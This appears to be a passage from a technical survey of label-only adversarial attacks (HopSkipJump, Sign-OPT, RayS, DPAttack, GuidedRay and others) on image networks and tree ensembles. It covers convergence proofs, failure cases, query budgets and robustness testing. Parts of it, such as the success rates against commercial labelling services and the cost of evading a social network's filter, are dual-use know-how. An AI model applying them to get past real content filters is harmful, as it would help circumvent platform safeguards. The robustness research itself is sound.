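For OPT, Cheng and colleagues assume that g has a gradient, which changes at a limited rate as θ changes. They prove that the average squared length of the gradient over a run falls to δ² within on the order of d/δ² iterations, where δ is now the accuracy wanted. At a point where the gradient is zero, called a stationary point, a tiny turn of the direction changes the distance by a negligible amount compared with the size of the turn. They also say a similar proof covers a g that has kinks but no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, with on the order of d²/δ³ iterations.

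The Sign-OPT theorem assumes a smooth g with a gradient of limited length, and errors that are symmetrically distributed around a single peak. After T iterations with Q random vectors each, the expected length of the gradient is at most of order √d/√T + d/√Q. More iterations don't shrink the second term, which is small only if Q is larger than d², or over 20 billion vectors per iteration for a large image. The attack uses 200, so this guarantee doesn't explain its good results in practice.

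For HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues assume a classifier with two labels and a twice-differentiable score difference. The gradient of this difference must change at a limited rate, and its length must stay above some fixed minimum everywhere on the boundary. Without that minimum, some points might have no definite normal direction. They also assume that the attacker knows the exact normal at every step. Under these assumptions, they prove that the line from the original to the current point gradually lines up with the normal, which again means that the point is stationary. The proof uses step sizes equal to the current distance divided by t^q, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The actual algorithm uses estimated normals and q = 1/2, which is just outside this range. They prove separately that the average of the estimate approaches the true normal as the probes move closer to the boundary.

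The attack uses only the classifier's labels, so the classifier's own score function doesn't have to meet these conditions, as long as some smooth score function would give the same labels. A network with masked gradients can qualify, but a classifier whose boundary has sharp corners can't.

A stationary point is not always the closest boundary point in its neighbourhood. Suppose the inputs with the original label form an ellipse centred on the original, which reaches 1 unit up and down and 2 units left and right. The nearest adversarial inputs are about 1 unit away. An attack that reaches the boundary at the far right is 2 units away, and the normal there points straight away from the original. HopSkipJump with exact normals would step out and return to the same point at every iteration. In practice, errors in estimating the normal would soon move the attack off this point. They are much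 less likely to move it off a local minimum, where every nearby point on the boundary is farther from the original.

### Jumps and missed crossings

OPT relies on g changing gradually, but g can jump even when the boundary is smooth. Cheng and colleagues call g "usually continuous" and write that their method converges "as long as the boundary is smooth".

Suppose the original is again (0, 0), and the adversarial regions are a disc of radius 0.2 centred at (1, 0) and everything beyond a wall at x₁ = 3. A ray along the x₁ axis enters the disc at a distance of 0.8. As the ray turns, this distance grows, until at 11.5° the ray only grazes the disc, at a distance of 0.98. If it turns any further, it misses the disc and reaches the wall at a distance of 3.06. So g jumps from 0.98 to 3.06, although the disc and the wall both have smooth edges.

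This jump breaks the assumptions of both theorems about g. It can also distort the OPT estimate. If one of the 20 random vectors turns the ray off the disc, g changes by about 2.08, and dividing by 0.005 gives a slope of 416. Ordinary slopes in this example are around 1 or 2, so the average points almost entirely along that vector. Sign-OPT is less sensitive because it counts any increase in g as +1, regardless of size.

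A different problem arises when the attack starts from beyond the wall. Suppose it has an adversarial input on the x₁ axis at a distance of 4 and uses binary search to find the boundary. It tests 2, which has the original label, so it then searches only between 2 and 4 and ends at 3. It misses the disc, which is on the same ray between 0.8 and 1.2. The same happens from any starting distance beyond the wall, because the first midpoint in front of the wall is always at least 1.5 from the original, and the search then continues outward.

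Binary search finds a point where the label changes, but this is guaranteed to be the nearest such point only if the ray crosses the boundary once. The one-query test in Sign-OPT and RayS has a similar weakness. If the point at the old distance has the original label, the ray may still have passed through an adversarial region before reaching that point. Chen and Gu's claim that the distance in such a direction "can only be worse" is true only if the ray hasn't passed through one.

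Testing evenly spaced points first, as OPT does at the start of a run, can prevent the mistake. Along the x₁ axis, a spacing of 0.1 is easily small enough to detect the disc. Close to 11.5°, though, the ray passes through so little of the disc that any fixed spacing will miss it in some directions. OPT also uses this slower search only for the first direction, then switches to a local search. If a run starts on a ray that hits the wall and then turns towards the disc, the local search follows the wall to (3, 0).

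RayS can't find this disc because its rays run diagonally and miss it. It reports the wall instead, at an L-infinity distance of 3 rather than 0.8. The restriction to equal changes is harmless when the boundary is flat, but it can cause RayS to miss a small, isolated region.

### Restarts and BOSH

The simplest remedy for a local minimum is to run the attack again from another starting point and keep the best result. In the example, about 6% of random directions hit the disc, so a few dozen attempts would probably be enough. Restarting is impractical for equally narrow targets in many dimensions, because random directions almost never hit them, just as random queries almost never land in a small, isolated pocket. Restarts help when several good-sized regions of starting points lead the attack to different minima.

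It seems common for an attack's result to depend on its starting point. *BOSH* ran Sign-OPT from about 400 random starting points on a single image of a handwritten digit. On a neural network, the final L2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. A strong white-box attack, also run from about 400 starting points, ended between 1.41 and 1.47. The decision-based attack was less consistent, but its best run found a smaller distance than any white-box run. On boosted trees, the distances ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so a single run could overstate the smallest known distance by a factor of three.

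BOSH reduces the work of restarts by not finishing all of them. It starts with 30 directions and runs an existing attack, such as Sign-OPT, on each for a limited number of iterations. It then replaces the worst half with new directions. To choose these, it divides all the directions it has recorded into the best 20% and the rest, and draws new ones from the areas where the best have clustered. It repeats the process with longer runs each time. Most of the best final directions came from the replacements.

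BOSH can still drop a direction that starts badly but would have ended best. It also relies on the underlying attack to measure distances correctly, so if the line search misses a boundary crossing, BOSH misses it too.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept these designs and made particular steps more efficient. In *ADBA* (2025), Wang, Zuo and colleagues pointed out that RayS measures distances more precisely than it needs to. To choose between two directions, an attack only needs to find one distance at which only one of them is adversarial.

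ADBA creates two candidate directions by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately, then tests both at the best distance so far. Suppose that distance is 0.4, and the boundary lies at 0.31 in the first direction and 0.22 in the second. Both candidates are adversarial at 0.4, so ADBA tries 0.2, where neither is. It then tries 0.3, where only the second is, so it keeps that direction and records 0.3 as the new best distance. If neither candidate had been adversarial at 0.4, ADBA would have kept the old direction.

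An improved version chooses the trial distance so that each candidate has a 50% chance of being adversarial there. If the two outcomes are independent, each trial separates the candidates half the time. A comparison then takes two trials on average, or four queries.

Saving queries this way makes ADBA less useful for measuring robustness. The distance it records is only an upper limit, 0.3 instead of 0.22 in the example. ADBA also doesn't compare the winner with the direction it replaces, so it can give up a better direction for a worse one. Wang and colleagues found that the comparison didn't help enough to justify the extra queries. The attack stops as soon as it gets within the allowed perturbation size, so it looks for any adversarial example within that size, not the closest one.

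Xu and colleagues speed up Sign-OPT with momentum, a standard optimization technique. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction that accumulates the trend of earlier moves. In each round, it combines this direction with the current one to predict where the search is heading, estimates the gradient there, and uses that estimate to update both directions.

A second version, PARS-OPT, is for attackers who have a substitute model, whose gradient it uses alongside the random vectors. With random vectors alone, the estimated gradient for a large image is at about 88° to the true one, so even a mediocre substitute could improve the estimate greatly. The substitute only provides directions, and the attack still uses the target's labels to determine how far to move along each one.

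Xu and colleagues prove that, under what they call standard assumptions, the expected gap between the current distance and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations. This is a stronger guarantee than reaching a stationary point. No such guarantee can hold for every classifier, since an attack that follows the wall to (3, 0) never closes the gap to the disc.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves the first direction that a RayS-type attack tries. DPAttack divides the original image into small squares and measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies from square to square. It then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the sign of each value, all without querying the classifier. On a ResNet-50 network, the median L-infinity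 distance to the boundary was 0.069 in such a direction, compared with 0.533 in the direction RayS starts with.

The explanation is less convincing than the result. Liu and colleagues argue that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. On ResNet-50, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.91 and 0.96 for the two colour channels, but only 0.03 for brightness, to which the networks were far more sensitive. Something else may make these directions effective on that network.

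DPAttack then flips signs as RayS does, but groups neighbouring numbers that already have the same sign instead of cutting the image into equal blocks. This leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 groups in a large image, compared with about 150,000 separate numbers. Liu and colleagues also prove that RayS approximates the signs of the gradient of the classifier's error, provided it makes few mistakes in choosing blocks. The theorem applies only where that gradient exists, although RayS can run without it.

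Finding a first direction is harder in a targeted attack. RayS can't start from an example of the target class, because it needs a direction with equal-sized changes in every coordinate. An attacker can take the signs of the difference between the target example and the original, but a ray in that direction may never reach the target class.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often directions taken from example images reach the target class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 10.1% of directions taken from target-class examples did, compared with 0.5% of those taken from other images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the rates were 38.7% and 21.5%.

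GuidedRay therefore tries many different directions before refining any of them, because very similar directions tend to fail together. It varies the target-class examples, checks each resulting direction with a single query, and passes the first that works to RayS. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of finding a usable direction, but 20 nearly identical directions would do little better than one.

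### Which algorithm to use

For L2 distance and a classifier with a fairly smooth boundary, such as an ordinary neural network, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT are reasonable choices. Cheng and colleagues found that they performed similarly on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, though Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original image. ARS-OPT is a newer alternative, and PARS-OPT is worth trying if the tester has a similar model to use as a substitute.

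For untargeted attacks measured in L-infinity, the RayS family is the natural choice. Chen and Gu reported that, against a ResNet-50 with a distance limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of ImageNet images and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Chen and colleagues had reduced HopSkipJump's median distance to 0.017 on the same type of network after only 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images were well within the limit. The two teams may have used different settings.

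A comparison with white-box attacks is better evidence for RayS, because it doesn't depend on how anyone ran HopSkipJump. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, RayS reduced accuracy to 54.0%, and the strongest white-box attack in the test reduced it to 50.6%. Testers who only need to know whether an adversarial example exists within a distance limit can save queries with ADBA or DPAttack. Those who want to know the distance should let RayS run past the limit.

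For targeted attacks in L-infinity, the choice is between GuidedRay and the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump. Yuan and colleagues found that plain RayS had no consistent advantage over other methods for these attacks. GuidedRay had the highest success rates in their tests, but it needs at least one example of the target class, as HopSkipJump normally does.

None of the smoothness assumptions hold for decision trees and other classifiers with jagged boundaries. The Boundary Attack and RayS are the easiest to justify for these classifiers because they only compare labels and never estimate a slope. Results on boosted trees vary, which is a good reason to run any of these algorithms from many starting points.

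## How many queries an attack takes

An attack on an ordinary image network can take from five queries to more than a million. The number depends on the size of the input, the algorithm, whether the attacker wants a particular label, and how small the change has to be.

### Why larger inputs cost more

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use most of their queries as random probes to estimate a direction. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) counted the queries in attacks on an ImageNet network. Probes made up 93% of HopSkipJump's queries and 77% of Sign-OPT's, and the rest measured distances to the boundary.

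The number of probes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, d. To see why, suppose the boundary is flat and the attack probes around a point exactly on it. Scale the probes so that each coordinate has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. HopSkipJump reverses every probe that gets the original label, so each one adds a positive amount along the normal direction, on average √(2/π), or about 0.80. In each of the other d − 1 directions, a probe is as likely to add as to subtract, so n probes add up to only about √n. The total is therefore about 0.80n long in the right direction and √(n(d − 1)) long sideways. The cosine C of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is then about

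C = 1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n))

and solving for n gives

n = (π/2) · (d − 1) · C²/(1 − C²)

This is the noiseless case of a formula that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for classifiers whose answers are random. Attacking those classifiers takes more probes. The table applies the noiseless case to three common image sizes. The last column gives the number of queries in one of HopSkipJump's binary searches for L2 distance.

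| Input | Coordinates | Probes for a cosine of 0.3 | Cosine from 100 probes | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 by 28 | 784 | 122 | 0.27 | 15 |
| Small colour photograph, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 477 | 0.14 | 18 |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 23,400 | 0.02 | 26 |

Most of the queries are probes. The binary search needs few, because its query count grows only with the logarithm of d. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in its first round, which gives an estimate about 74° from the true normal for a digit and about 89° for a large photograph. While C is small, doubling it takes four times as many probes.

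An estimate at 89° can still help a great deal early on. Suppose the attack has reached a flat boundary at a distance of 50 from the original input, and the nearest boundary point is at a distance of 1. HopSkipJump's first step is as long as the current distance. With the exact normal, the step and the return to the boundary would reduce the distance from 50 to 1.4. With a cosine of 0.27, the distance falls to about 4.9, and with a cosine of 0.02, to about 35, so the attack on the large photograph makes progress but needs many more rounds.

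HopSkipJump runs few rounds, though, because it uses more probes in each successive round. On a large photograph, 1,000 queries are enough for about 5 rounds, 5,000 for about 16, and 20,000 for about 42. Even in the 42nd round, with about 650 probes, the cosine is only 0.05.

The formula covers a single estimate, but the total number of queries also depends on the number of rounds, which depends partly on the shape of the boundary. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's progress leveled off sooner on digits than on larger images, and on ImageNet it was still improving after 25,000 queries. They suggest that both the input size and the smoothness of the boundary affect how many queries the attack needs.

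Attackers can reduce d by limiting the probes to a smaller set of patterns. Xu and colleagues tried this with ARS-OPT on Swin Transformer, an image network with 150,528 inputs. After 10,000 queries, the mean L2 distance was 7.21 with unrestricted probes and 3.99 with probes from a 9,408-dimensional subspace. For this subspace, the formula gives about 1,460 probes instead of 23,400 to reach a cosine of 0.3, but that cosine is measured against only the part of the normal that lies within the subspace. If the classifier is mostly sensitive to other patterns, the restriction will exclude the best directions. The restriction also didn't help when the attack used two substitute models to suggest directions, as the mean distance was 3.23 without it and 3.85 with it.

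RayS, ADBA and DPAttack don't estimate a normal, so the formula doesn't apply to them. This partly explains how they can succeed within a few hundred queries, although they also measure distance differently.

### From a million queries to a few thousand

Brendel and colleagues counted the model calls needed to find an adversarial example for ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million. DeepFool, a white-box attack, ran the network forwards about 7 times and computed 37 gradients. A more thorough white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner needed 16,000 of each.

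The figure of 1.2 million is for running the attack until it converges. A tester who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 calls, the image would clearly have looked like a cat to people, with no trace of the dog, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

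Chen and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 and compared three attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median L2 distance after each number of queries.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | Untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
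| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | Targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, HopSkipJump's untargeted distances correspond to typical changes of about 6.4, 1.5 and 0.6 to each number in the image. Its targeted distance corresponds to a change of 47 after 1,000 queries, which anyone would notice, and 7 after 20,000.

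### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to reach a specific wrong class, which may not be the nearest one, and the added difficulty tends to grow with the number of classes. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median targeted distance was 1.3 times the untargeted one for digits and 1.6 times for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which both have 10 classes. It was nearly 5 times for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 13 times for ImageNet, which has 1,000.

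The targeted distance was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 (0.29 versus 0.21), and the untargeted distance was smaller (0.06 versus 0.13). CIFAR-100 has more classes, but its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, so image size can't explain these differences.

The comparison with white-box attacks also depends on whether the attack is targeted. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump came close to the distances of targeted white-box attacks with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the untargeted version matched the targeted white-box distances after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the targeted version didn't match them within 25,000.

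### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Untargeted attacks in L-infinity now need only a few hundred queries or fewer. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs with a distance limit of 0.05. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded within each query budget.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
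| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The DPAttack column shows a version that uses about 15 queries per image to choose one of its settings. With that setting fixed in advance, the attack succeeded on 20.5% of images within five queries. The choice of algorithm matters most when few queries are allowed, and at 5,000 queries it makes no difference to the success rate.

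A large CLIP model, which classifies images by matching them to text labels, took more queries to attack. With the same limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 50.0% of images within 100 queries, 78.5% within 1,000 and all within 40,000.

Commercial image-labelling services seemed easier to attack than ResNet-50. With a limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 100% of images against Imagga and Google, 90% against Baidu and 75% against Tencent. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. The services may really be more fragile, but they also use many overlapping labels, so a change of label might mean less than it does on ImageNet.

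For L2 distance, Xu and colleagues attacked another CLIP model and counted an attack as successful if the altered image was less than √(0.001d) from the original, or about 12.3 for a large photograph. With 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, and PARS-OPT, which used two substitute models, on 78.8%. On this model, good substitutes helped much more than the improved search did.

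Yuan and colleagues tested GuidedRay on targeted L-infinity attacks, using 1,000 images from each dataset and one example image of the target class per attack. The last column shows the results for HopSkipJump with the same example images.

| Data and network | Distance limit | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% | 51.8% |
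| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

The limit for ImageNet is very generous, letting every pixel value change by a fifth of its full range, but GuidedRay still failed on most of the images. With 30 example images per attack, the success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. A tester who has plenty of examples should use them before making more queries.

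On the adversarially trained network, HopSkipJump's success rate rose only from 0.9% at 500 queries to 1.2% at 5,000. When the gain is this small, a tester will probably learn more from trying a different attack or a larger distance limit than from running another few thousand queries.

### Comparing query counts

A query count means little without the distance limit, because choosing a larger limit can greatly reduce the count. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted attacks on one ImageNet network, HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to succeed on half of the images with an L2 limit of 9.75, and 20,000 with a limit of 0.84.

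Comparisons between results that use different measures of distance are even less reliable. On CLIP models, DPAttack reached 78.5% success with 1,000 queries, and PARS-OPT reached 78.8% with 10,000. But DPAttack may change all d numbers in the image by 0.05, which would make the L2 distance 0.05√d, while PARS-OPT had to stay within about 0.032√d. The two attacks were also tested on different models and photographs.

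The average number of queries can also be misleading, because papers usually calculate it from successful attacks only. An attack that fails on difficult images can therefore have a low average. On ResNet-50 with a budget of 5,000 queries, Liu and colleagues report an average of 210 for HopSkipJump and 522 for RayS, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 21% of images and RayS on all of them.

One remedy is to divide all the queries, including those from failed runs, by the number of successes. In Yuan and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, successful runs took an average of 1,664 queries for RayS and 1,628 for GuidedRay. If every failed run used all 5,000 allowed queries, RayS used about 9,500 queries per adversarial example and GuidedRay about 2,800. Yuan and colleagues also report that RayS needed 1,329 queries to succeed on 20% of all the images, while GuidedRay needed 640. This measure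 includes the failures without assuming how many queries they used.

The two studies also report different averages. Xu and colleagues report mean distances, which a few very resistant images can raise a lot. Their mean for HopSkipJump on Swin Transformer was 10.64 after 10,000 queries, while Chen's team found a median of 2.30 on ResNet-50 after only 5,000. The networks differ, but the choice of average probably accounts for part of the gap.

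Results can vary between laboratories even when the network and the distance limit are similar. HopSkipJump did far worse in the RayS paper than in its own, and the 21% that Liu's team found is about as low. Debenedetti and colleagues, however, needed about 3,600 queries with HopSkipJump to reach a median L-infinity distance of 8/255, or 0.031, on a ResNet-50, which fits the original medians of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. Anyone who wants to show that a new attack is better should first check that the old one performs as well as originally reported.

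Small differences in success rate may be due to chance. In Liu's results, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 23.0% with 3,000 queries to 21.0% with 5,000. Extending a run can't lower its success rate, so these were presumably separate runs. With 200 images and a success rate near 20%, the standard error is almost three percentage points.

### When some queries cost more than others

So far, every query has counted the same. This is reasonable for a tester who pays a fixed price per query or runs the classifier on their own computer. For an attacker trying to get past a filter, however, a query that the filter blocks may be much more expensive than one that it lets through. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost as

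cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost when the classifier returns the label the attacker is trying to avoid. On a social network, for example, a blocked picture can lead to a suspended account. In an authorised test of a fraud detector, the extra cost might be the time of the person who has to review each alert.

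The table gives the median number of queries that attacks on a ResNet-50 needed to reach a median distance of 10 in L2 or 8/255 in L-infinity. Each attack tried to make the classifier give an ImageNet photograph any label other than its original one.

| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
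| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of the queries got the unwanted label in every case. This is expected for attacks that work close to the boundary, since about half of the random probes around a boundary point fall on the original side. The Boundary Attack and RayS have higher shares because many of the moves they try are bad, and a bad move usually gets the original label.

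Counting flagged queries more heavily doesn't change the order of these attacks within either measure of distance, but it does change the gaps between them. OPT needs about 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack. If each flagged query counts as 100 extra queries, OPT's total is only 1.3 times the Boundary Attack's.

How much worse a flagged query is for the attacker is often hard to estimate, so Debenedetti's team recommend reporting both counts and letting readers apply their own weights. Their experiments mostly gave unflagged queries no weight. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) extended the approach to any ratio of weights, giving an ordinary query a weight of 1 and a query that returns the original label a weight of c*. Earlier attacks in effect assumed that c* was 1 or infinite.

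Salmani and colleagues use the social network X to show why the number of flagged queries can matter as well as the total. They say that a user can make up to 2,400 posts a day, but that X suspends an account after roughly 5 to 10 posts that break its rules. If the limit is ten and half of an attacker's queries break the rules, the account lasts for about 20 queries. HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would be about 95 times the limit of ten. Such a filter may be much harder to attack in practice than you would expect from the total number of queries.

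### Setting a budget

Price and speed limit how many queries an attacker can make. If a query costs a tenth of a cent, an attack that uses 20,000 queries per image costs $20 for one image and $20,000 for a thousand. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take 11 hours. Testing a thousand images with 20,000 queries each would take nearly eight days. Services may also limit these attacks by logging queries and comparing them with one another, although researchers have defeated some detectors that do this.

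Two attacks that use the same number of queries can take different amounts of time, because some have to wait for each answer before choosing the next query. HopSkipJump can send all the probes for one gradient estimate together, and these probes make up most of its queries. The Boundary Attack has to wait for nearly every answer before it can choose its next query.

Within these limits, the query budget should depend on what the tester wants to know. For an untargeted L-infinity test of an ordinary ImageNet network with a perturbation limit of 0.05, 1,000 queries per image should find most of the adversarial examples that a RayS-type attack can find. Estimating the smallest L2 distance with HopSkipJump takes at least 20,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks on ImageNet need more. These figures are for a single run, so using ten starting points takes ten times as many queries. The total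 also includes the queries used to find each starting point.

Before testing an unfamiliar classifier, it helps to run the attack on a few dozen inputs with a much larger query budget than seems necessary, recording the smallest distance found so far after every query. If the distances are still falling quickly at the planned budget, that budget is too small to measure robustness. In the ImageNet results above, stopping HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries instead of 20,000 would have nearly tripled the reported median distance.

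The same record can give the success rate for any smaller budget and any distance limit, so one long run can replace several short ones. This doesn't work for attacks such as ADBA that stop as soon as they reach the distance limit.

Testers normally attack only the inputs that the classifier gets right, so an attack's success rate differs from the loss of accuracy it causes. For untargeted attacks, Chen's team calculate the accuracy under attack as the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. If a classifier is right on 75% of inputs and an attack succeeds on 92% of those within the query budget, its accuracy under attack is 6%.

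## Testing decision trees and other models without gradients

Most of the query counts so far come from neural networks, whose boundaries are fairly smooth. Decision trees lack smooth boundaries, so they are a harder test of the claim that decision-based attacks work on any classifier. The attacks find adversarial examples for trees, but when there are hundreds of features, these examples can be more than ten times as far from the original input as the closest possible one. Researchers can easily measure this gap because they can often compute the smallest distance for a tree model exactly.

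### How trees divide the input space

Each test in a decision tree compares one feature with a fixed value, called a split. The tests leading to a leaf limit some of an input's features to intervals, so the inputs that reach that leaf fill a box with faces parallel to the axes. The box may extend to infinity on some sides.

Most practical models are ensembles of many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting, which the popular programs XGBoost and LightGBM use, adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. With two labels and K trees, a boosted ensemble's answer is

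f(x) = sign(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x))

where each tree's output depends only on the leaf that x reaches. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the overlap of those K boxes is a smaller box. The score is constant inside it and can jump at its faces. Crossing a face changes the label only if the jump takes the total past zero, so the decision boundary consists of pieces of these faces, joined at right-angled edges and corners.

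You can easily find the point in any one box nearest to the original input by moving each feature just far enough to enter the box's interval. The difficulty is choosing the box. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) attacked a boosted model of handwritten digits in which a comparison between two digits involves 400 trees, each up to eight tests deep. That allows up to 256⁴⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10⁹⁶³, although many are impossible because their boxes don't overlap. Finding the smallest change is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so an exact search can take exponentially long.

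### HopSkipJump at a corner

Suppose a tree changes its label when x₁ and x₂ are both greater than 0.5, and the original input is (0, 0). The boundary has a vertical face at x₁ = 0.5 and a horizontal face at x₂ = 0.5. They meet at (0.5, 0.5), the boundary point nearest to the original input, at an L2 distance of 0.71.

HopSkipJump has reached (0.5, 0.9) on the vertical face and has the exact normal, which points right. It first moves 1.03, its current distance from the original, to (1.53, 0.9). On the way back to the original, x₂ falls to 0.5 before x₁ does, so the attack lands on the horizontal face at (0.85, 0.5). The normal there points up, and the next round returns the attack to the vertical face.

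| Rounds completed | Boundary point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.90) | 1.03 |
| 1 | (0.85, 0.5) | 0.99 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.70) | 0.86 |
| 3 | (0.71, 0.5) | 0.87 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.66) | 0.83 |
| 5 | (0.66, 0.5) | 0.83 |

The attack works, but it zigzags, and the distance grows slightly in the third round. Five rounds remove 62% of the excess distance, while two rounds removed over 90% in the earlier example with a straight diagonal boundary. The distance is still 0.79 after 10 rounds and about 0.73 after 100, because every step overshoots the corner and the steps shrink only with the square root of the round number.

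HopSkipJump's convergence theorem doesn't cover this boundary because it isn't smooth, and the theorem's conclusion is also false here. The line from the original input to the current point approaches 45°, but the boundary's normals always point right or up, so the line never aligns with them.

Real attacks have to estimate the normal from random probes, which can help at a corner. If the probes reach both faces, their average points diagonally, which is the best direction. But each probe's length is the current distance divided by the number of features. For a digit with 784 pixels at a distance of 3, that is about 0.004, so the probes usually reach only one face.

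A more serious problem is that the attack can miss a closer box. If the tree also changes its label where x₁ is less than 0.3 and x₂ is greater than 0.6, the smallest distance becomes 0.60, straight up from the original. HopSkipJump takes the same steps as before, because none of its lines back to the original passes through the new region. An attack that moves along the boundary in small steps can't reach the new region either, because a strip with the original label separates the two regions. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the regions are connected, but the attack would first have to move farther from the original to reach the better one.

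The extra region also makes the distance that OPT minimizes jump as the direction turns, as the disc did in an earlier example. Cheng and colleagues plot a boosted-tree model for which this distance changes continuously. Here, however, a ray just below 63.4° meets the vertical face at a distance of 1.12, while a ray just above 63.4° enters the new region at 0.67. The starting point (0.5, 0.9) lies at 60.9°, so a turn of 2.5° would have found the closer region, but the search has no reason to turn that way based on the nearby distances.

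### Tests on boosted trees and a random forest

Cheng and colleagues ran OPT on two LightGBM models. One classified simulated particle collisions from the HIGGS dataset, and the other classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 98% accuracy. The table shows the average L2 distance at three query budgets.

| HIGGS queries | HIGGS distance | MNIST queries | MNIST distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,229 | 0.346 | 5,125 | 0.611 |
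| 11,139 | 0.218 | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| 29,598 | 0.170 | 32,230 | 0.551 |

The lack of a gradient did not protect the trees. The digit model was easier to fool than a convolutional network for the same task, on which OPT's average distance was still 1.01 after 126,486 queries.

These results don't show how close OPT came to the smallest distance. On MNIST, the last 20,000 queries reduced the distance by only about 1%, but the distances would level off whether the attack had nearly reached the minimum or was stuck at a poor corner.

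Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a random forest behind a binarization step, which turns every pixel above a threshold fully on and every other pixel fully off. The attack submitted grey-scale digits and received only the final labels. With a threshold of 0.1, about 96% of its adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 of the original images after 1,000 queries.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a tester could fool the forest on most digits with one query and no search. Raising all 784 pixels from 0 to just above 0.1 moves the image a distance of only √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. The forest would then receive a completely white image and return the same label for every digit.

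A threshold of 0.5 makes a better test because turning on a black pixel then takes a change of 0.5, so a distance of 3 is enough to turn on only 36 of them. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 with 3,000 queries, and with 25,000 it succeeded within that distance on 99% of images. The Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries, which is enough to turn on 100 black pixels.

HopSkipJump uses labels more efficiently than the Boundary Attack, and this seems to have mattered more than the forest's jagged boundary. The jaggedness might be expected to favor the Boundary Attack, which doesn't assume a smooth boundary. HopSkipJump estimates a gradient, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a forest has no true gradient to approximate.

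### Security classifiers in 2026

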